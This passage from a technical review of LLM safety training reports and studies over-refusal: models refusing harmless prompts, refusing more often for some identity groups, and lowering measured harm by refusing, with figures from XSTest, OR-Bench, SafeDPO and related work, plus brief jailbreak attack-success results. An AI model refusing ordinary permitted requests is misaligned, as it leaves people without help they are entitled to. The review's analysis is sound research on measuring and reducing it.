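To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B with DPO. They chose old models without safety training so that any change in safety would come from the dataset. After training on the helpfulness data alone, the models refused fewer than 2% of unsafe prompts. After training on the full dataset, they refused between 44% and 63% of unsafe prompts, but also between 16% and 34% of safe ones.

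A program counted refusals by searching each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so an apology for not understanding the question could count as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. In many of the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, the assistant fails to understand the question, so part of the apparent gain in safety may come from the model learning to respond as if it didn't understand.

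The errors also varied across groups of people. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish", for example, appear more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness prompts. In a test that inserted 50 such identity terms into otherwise identical questions, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe questions about African Americans and 20% of those about older people. Removing all training prompts with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for almost every group. This suggests that the model had partly learned to associate certain groups with harm.

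Chehbouni and colleagues also read 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset. Half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable consequence of safety. The audit suggests that some of this trade-off comes from poor data. The two goals do conflict when a user asks for help with a murder, but refusing to answer a harmless question about an ethnic group doesn't improve safety.

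### Better reward models and better results

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately common reward models rank answers in HH-RLHF, and whether accuracy matters for training, in *Elephant in the Room*. They first cleaned the data by having GPT-4 choose the better answer in each pair four times, without regard to the original label. They kept pairs on which GPT-4 made the same choice at least three times, and removed those with toxic preferred answers, identical answers or an empty answer.

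On the mixed test set, Starling-34B, the best open reward model in the study, reached 80.2% accuracy, while Beaver-7B reached 46.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. DPO models did poorly when their log probabilities served as rewards, with 54.1% for Pythia-2.8B and 67.7% for LLaMA-7B. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation of why PECAN, which relies on such scores, did worse than MoCAN.

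Beaver-7B's result needs caution. It ranked 61.8% of the harmlessness pairs correctly, but only 25.4% of the pairs in the basic helpfulness set. That is far below chance, which means the model fairly consistently preferred the wrong answer. But it scored above 60% on the other two helpfulness sets and 87.4% on the chat section of RewardBench, a separate test of reward models. A set-up error, such as an unsuitable conversation template, could explain this pattern better than poor judgement of helpfulness. The cleaned labels also come from GPT-4, so accuracy here largely measures agreement with GPT-4. On the Peking University data, where most papers use it, Beaver's reward model had ranked about 78% of pairs correctly.

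Liu and colleagues then trained language models with PPO against four reward models of similar size. The last two columns show the average scores a reward model gave the trained models' answers, where higher is better.

| Training reward model | Accuracy, harmlessness | Accuracy, helpfulness | Result, harmlessness | Result, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 61.8% | 25.4% | −8.9 | −8.6 |
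| Ziya-7B | 70.5% | 70.0% | −8.3 | −8.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6% | 71.4% | −7.9 | −7.2 |
| Starling-7B | 75.8% | 79.5% | −7.1 | −7.5 |

More accurate reward models generally gave better results. For harmlessness, ranking the reward models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by result. For helpfulness, Pythia gave a better result than Starling even though it was less accurate. Four reward models are too few to establish how strong the relationship is. Since another reward model scored the results, a language model could also do well because the reward models used for training and testing happened to give high scores to the same kinds of responses.

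Liu and colleagues compared two candidate scorers with human ratings of answers from an Alpaca-7B model trained with PPO. GPT-J, which earlier alignment papers had used for evaluation, matched the human ratings poorly, while Starling-34B matched them reasonably well. They compared averages over five groups of answers from each test set, so the results show only whether a scorer tracks broad differences in quality.

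Replacing the Ziya reward model with Starling improved the harmlessness result by 1.2 points without any change to the training algorithm. If two papers use different reward models, the reward models may explain more of the difference between their results than the alignment methods do.

### Checks on the scores

The easiest check is to use a separate scorer. Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" reward model and cost model on data from all three rounds, and used them to compare the Beaver language models on a common scale. The unified models ranked 73.95% of helpfulness pairs and 70.44% of harmlessness pairs correctly, and classified 85.83% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. But they learned from the same annotators' labels as the scorers used in training, so they probably share many of those scorers' errors. Their scores are good for comparing rounds, but are weaker evidence that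 people would agree with the results.

Peng and colleagues could have run a similar check with little extra work. They had trained another reward model and cost model from Llama-3.2-3B to help PPO estimate expected scores, and this cost model was accurate enough to use, correctly classifying 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. It had a different base model from Beaver's, though it was also trained on the Peking University labels.

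General-purpose judges are more independent, since nobody trained them on the Peking University labels. GPT-4o mini's judgments of CAID mostly supported the Beaver scores. On the prompts Dai and colleagues used for GPT-4's ratings, it tended to score CAID's answers above those of one-shot alignment for both helpfulness and safety. On 100 harmful AdvBench requests, it favoured CAID on safety at every target and on helpfulness at all but one. These results make it less likely that CAID's advantage comes only from exploiting the Beaver models.

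The judges aren't completely independent, however. The safety prompts for both RePO and CAID list nearly the same 14 harm categories that guided the Peking University annotators, so the cost model and the judge could both miss a kind of harm that isn't on the list. Using several judges from the GPT family also adds less than using the same number of unrelated models would, because models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

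Error bars address a different problem, which is chance variation in the test sample. CAID's measured gain met six of seven targets, but the 95% interval lay entirely above the target for only three of them (5, 8 and 9). At the target of 7, for example, the measured gain was 7.14, with an interval from 6.44 to 7.84. The intervals for CAID and one-shot alignment never overlap for helpfulness, but for safety they overlap at targets of 6, 7 and 8, so those differences are less secure. Testing more prompts would narrow the intervals but would not reduce any bias in the Beaver models.

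Human labels can correct that bias, even when there are too few of them to score every answer. A judge first rates all the answers, and people then label a random sample of the same answers. The corrected estimate is

judge's average over all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) over the sample.

Suppose a judge rates 72% of 5,000 answers safe. People check 200 of them and disagree with the judge on 20, of which the judge had called 15 safe and 5 unsafe. The correction is (5 − 15)/200, or −5 percentage points, so the estimate becomes 67%. Its 95% interval is about ±4.5 points, compared with about ±6.5 points for the 200 human labels alone. The interval narrows as the judge agrees with people more often.

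The sample has to come from the models and prompts under comparison, because a judge that is accurate on Alpaca's crude answers may be less accurate on a newer model's subtler ones. Several people should also label each answer. Even trained annotators often disagree about safety, so one person's disagreement with a judge doesn't show which of them is wrong.

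## Refusals: separating safer answers from fewer answers

A model can lower its measured harm by refusing more often, without making its answers any safer. Average cost doesn't distinguish safer answers from more refusals, because a refusal has a low cost. The usual test prompts don't help either, since so many of them are harmful that a model could refuse nearly all of them and usually be right.

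### One request, four answers

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, quote an example in which the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A model could answer in several ways:

- Refusal: it replies that it can't discuss theft.
- Refusal with an alternative: it declines, but suggests asking the local police about crime prevention.
- Partial help: it recommends keeping expensive goods near the till, but doesn't describe any methods.
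- Safe full help: it lists common methods, such as switching price tags or distracting staff, and explains how to spot each one.

Over-refusal means refusing to help when a safe and plausible answer exists, as it does here. If the user had asked how to get past a shop's security tags unnoticed, the same refusal would be correct.

The invented results below show why a safety score needs three tests of helpfulness beside it.

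| | Harmful prompts: safe | Harmful prompts: safe and useful | Ordinary prompts: helpful | Harmless prompts that look harmful: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses at alarming words | 98% | 0% | 98% | 30% |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 98% | 95% |
| Also offers safe alternatives | 98% | 70% | 98% | 95% |

The model that refuses everything scores highest on safety alone. It is useless on ordinary prompts, but the other three models tie on those. Only harmless prompts that look harmful can show which model reacts to words instead of meaning. Helpfulness on harmful prompts is the only measure that rewards a model for offering safe alternatives.

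Averaging over all harmless prompts would hide most of this difference. If 1% of them look harmful, the model that refuses prompts containing alarming words helps with 97.3% of harmless requests, compared with 98.0% for the model that refuses only harmful ones.

### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in asking where to buy a can of coke. Others use figures of speech, set violence in a video game or ask about a historical event. The paper also includes 200 harmful counterparts made with small edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person.

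Three of the researchers sorted the answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which mixes the two. An answer that only suggests alternatives counts as a full refusal. The table combines full and partial refusals. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

| | Refusals of harmless prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
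| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

Röttger and colleagues think the models react too strongly to particular words, probably because words like "kill" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training. They couldn't check this because neither Meta nor Mistral had published the training data.

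XSTest measures willingness to answer rather than helpfulness, because it counts any direct attempt as compliance, however inaccurate. Its questions are short, single-turn and in English. Cui and colleagues reported that by 2024 Llama-3-70B answered nearly all the harmless questions properly, so a good score now shows little.

Counting refusals by keyword is unreliable here too. It gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on the harmless questions, partly because it counted the model's condolences for a dead hamster as a refusal.

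### OR-Bench

To get a larger and harder test, Cui and colleagues automated the writing.

1. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories.
2. The same model rewrote each one as five prompts that should be harmless but still likely to trigger a refusal.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each new prompt was safe. If they rejected a prompt, another model answered it, and the prompt could stay if they judged the answer safe.

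This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models refused. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts helps detect models that answer everything. A keyword search counts refusals on the full set, and GPT-4 counts them on the two smaller sets.

On the hard subset, refusal rates ranged from 3.0% for Llama-3.1-70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1. These rates greatly exaggerate how often the models refuse in ordinary use. They also disadvantage the models whose refusals were used to select the prompts.

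A more serious problem is that some of the "harmless" prompts may be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the prompts that passed their filter were harmful. *DDOR* (2026), which proposes a competing filter, reports human labels for 150 prompts from the hard subset and 150 from the harmful set. Of the prompts that people judged harmful, OR-Bench had labelled 28.28% as safe. This and the other published error rates imply that people judged 56 of the 150 hard prompts (37%) harmful.

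Both estimates could be right. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so choosing prompts that several models refused also selects for harmful prompts that the filter missed. If the 37% holds for the whole subset, a model that refused exactly the harmful prompts in it would have a measured over-refusal rate of 37%.

### SafeDPO on XSTest

Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO and its baselines on XSTest. SafeDPO reorders preference pairs so that an unsafe answer is never the preferred one. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, and both full and partial refusals of harmless prompts counted as over-refusal.

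| | Over-refusal | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| SafeBetter | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO gave 31 fewer unsafe answers to the 200 harmful prompts and refused 23 more of the 250 harmless ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful and 500 are harmless but look harmful, SafeDPO would give about 16 fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF and refuse 46 more harmless requests.

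The exact optimum under the strict constraint wouldn't refuse a harmless question, because a helpful safe answer has a higher reward than a refusal. The over-refusal that Kim and colleagues attribute to the constraint must therefore come from training, in which the model extends what it learned about harmful prompts to harmless ones with similar wording. SafeDPO's large margin may contribute, because the safe answers it favours are often refusals. Repeating the test at several margins would show how much it contributes.

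The P-SACPO model was as safe as the Safe RLHF model here and refused five fewer harmless prompts. Some over-refusal may therefore be avoidable, although a difference of five could easily be chance.

### HIPO: a constraint on following the system prompt

Adding a safety system prompt is an easy way to make a model more cautious, but it can increase refusals of harmless prompts more than refusals of harmful ones. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe, its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 points on harmless ones.

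Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, train models to follow system prompts of all kinds by making compliance a constraint:

maximise E[r_user(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[r_sys(x, y)] ≥ 0.7.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it serves the user (r_user) and, in a separate query, on how well it follows the system prompt (r_sys). The method uses GRPO with an adjustable multiplier. The training data consist of 1,800 pairs of system and user prompts. In half of the pairs the two prompts conflict, as when the system prompt allows the model to reply only with questions and the user wants a direct answer.

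To see whether this carries over to safety, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B with and without a safety system prompt on WildJailbreak, which contains jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them.

| | Over-refusal, without | Over-refusal, with | Attack success, without | Attack success, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.024 | 0.076 | 0.485 | 0.306 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.019 | 0.281 | 0.569 | 0.325 |
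| DPO | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.449 | 0.277 |
| HIPO | 0.029 | 0.086 | 0.423 | 0.226 |

With the safety prompt, over-refusal was 0.281 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.086 for HIPO. Most of this gap arose because fine-tuning raised over-refusal from the untrained model's 0.076. HIPO's main achievement is reducing successful attacks by eight percentage points with almost no increase in over-refusal. Chen and colleagues didn't compare HIPO with a fixed weight on compliance, so it is unclear how much the adjustable multiplier contributes.

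### An audit of refusal and compliance

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in 21 open-weight models, from Llama 2 to Qwen2.5 and the smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1. The study collected more than 7.1 million prompt-answer pairs from XSTest, OR-Bench and two datasets about social groups: ToxiGen, which contains hate speech, and BOLD, which contains mostly harmless text from Wikipedia. Two judges from different model families, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

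The table shows some of the OR-Bench results.

| | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to many harmful ones, so a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee safety. Qwen2.5-7B did well on both harmless and harmful prompts, so a model can limit harm without refusing often.

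Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between the two rates across all the models, and conclude that the rates are effectively independent. Cui and colleagues, however, had found that models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The results conflict partly because the studies count different things. A model can respond to a hateful question by correcting its premise, which is safe but isn't a refusal.

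Airavata also has a large effect on the result. Without it, the correlation in the published OR-Bench figures is about −0.4. With Airavata included, the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is about −0.3. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few models, but they suggest that a moderate trade-off remains. The audit is good evidence that a model can avoid the trade-off, but weaker evidence that no trade-off exists.

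Refusals also varied with the social group a prompt was about. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people, about twice its average. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9.0% of hateful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any model and group. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, although the differences between families were not statistically significant.

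The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal. Their rates had a correlation of 0.990, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.847. They agreed much less on harmful compliance, where the correlation was 0.356. For example, one judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmful ToxiGen prompts unsafe, while the other rated 1.12% unsafe. They disagreed mainly about answers that begin with a warning or help only indirectly, which are the answers that matter when a method replaces refusals with partial help.

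The audit's XSTest rates are probably too low. Each is a whole multiple of 1/450, which suggests that the denominator was all 450 prompts instead of the 250 harmless or 200 harmful ones. Dividing by the 250 harmless prompts would raise Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate from 4.2% to 7.6%.

### Safe-completion training

Training a model to choose between complying and refusing makes its response depend on how a request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for the current, wiring and battery needed to ignite a firework compound from 25 metres away. It gave full calculations, but refused when they asked for the same information in words that sounded more like a request for instructions.

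OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 to make the safety of the answer matter more than the apparent intent of the user. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s,

where s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and h measures helpfulness on the same scale. An answer can have a high h by doing what the user asked, or by supporting the user's underlying goals through safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

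Some invented scores for the firework question show how this works.

| | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact currents and resistances | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Standards to follow and data to request from the manufacturer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a few rough figures | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The score s can't exceed 1, so extra caution adds no reward and can't offset an unsafe answer elsewhere. The reward resembles RePO's rectified cost in this way. But it sets no limit on harm, and as the last row shows, a minor violation can increase the reward if it makes the answer helpful enough. A completely unhelpful refusal would get zero reward, the same as a dangerous answer, so the method relies on the helpfulness model scoring refusals above zero.

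Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons with refusal training, one between models that differed only in their safety training and one between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. A reasoning model graded four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous prompts safer but barely changed safety on clearly harmless or clearly malicious ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, the helpfulness of safe answers rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous prompts and by more than one point for malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

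The large gain on malicious prompts depends on the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and safety advice a 2. Human reviewers provide a better check. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing the scale or OpenAI's policy.

| | Safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
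| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. Reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe in the controlled pair, and half as many for GPT-5 as for o3. On prompts about dangerous biology, the grading model classified 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Later work has tested and varied the idea. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across the versions, changed their response after small rewordings, and sometimes gave answers that were unsafe even when they stayed general. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model to add an explanation and alternatives. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter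 model over-refused less after training to think through a risky reading of a request before giving a safe answer.

### Is refusing a harmful request unhelpful?

Researchers disagree about how to score a correct refusal. The *BeaverTails* definition of helpfulness ignores harm, so a refusal counts as unhelpful. The reward in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) instead gives the full 1.5 points to any safe answer to a harmful prompt, including a refusal. On a sensitive but acceptable prompt, it gives 1.5 to a safe answer that complies and 0.5 to a refusal. OpenAI's scoring is in between, giving a refusal more if it includes useful alternatives.

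The choice of evaluator can reverse a ranking, as it did for SafeDPO. Human annotators judged 86.8% of the starting model's answers helpful, but only about half of SafeDPO's. GPT-4, however, rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the methods, and the Beaver reward model also placed it above the starting model. Kim and colleagues explain that their annotators used different criteria from those used for the Peking University labels, and that GPT-4 may favour safer answers even when it judges helpfulness.

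To show the effect of each convention, the table lists three models' scores on the harmful prompt from the three-answer example: the best model with an average cost of zero, the best model that gives no unsafe answers, and a model that always refuses.

| Points for harmful help, refusal and safe partial help | Average cost of zero | No unsafe answers | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1: harm ignored | 1.09 | 0.64 | 0 |
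| 0, 1, 1: refusal fully helpful | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 1: only safe help counts | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0 |

If the helpfulness score ignores harm, the top-ranked model is the one that gives harmful help 41% of the time. If refusals get full marks, helpfulness becomes a second safety score, and no model can beat one that always refuses. Counting only safe help ranks the models most sensibly, but it treats a refusal and a harmful answer as equally bad, so it needs a separate safety score.

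There is less to dispute on harmless prompts, since refusing them helps nobody. But the score still depends on how a benchmark treats an answer that offers an alternative. If a licensed firework technician asks for ignition currents and gets a checklist for suppliers instead, the answer could earn 3 out of 4 on OpenAI's scale but would count as a full refusal under XSTest's rules.
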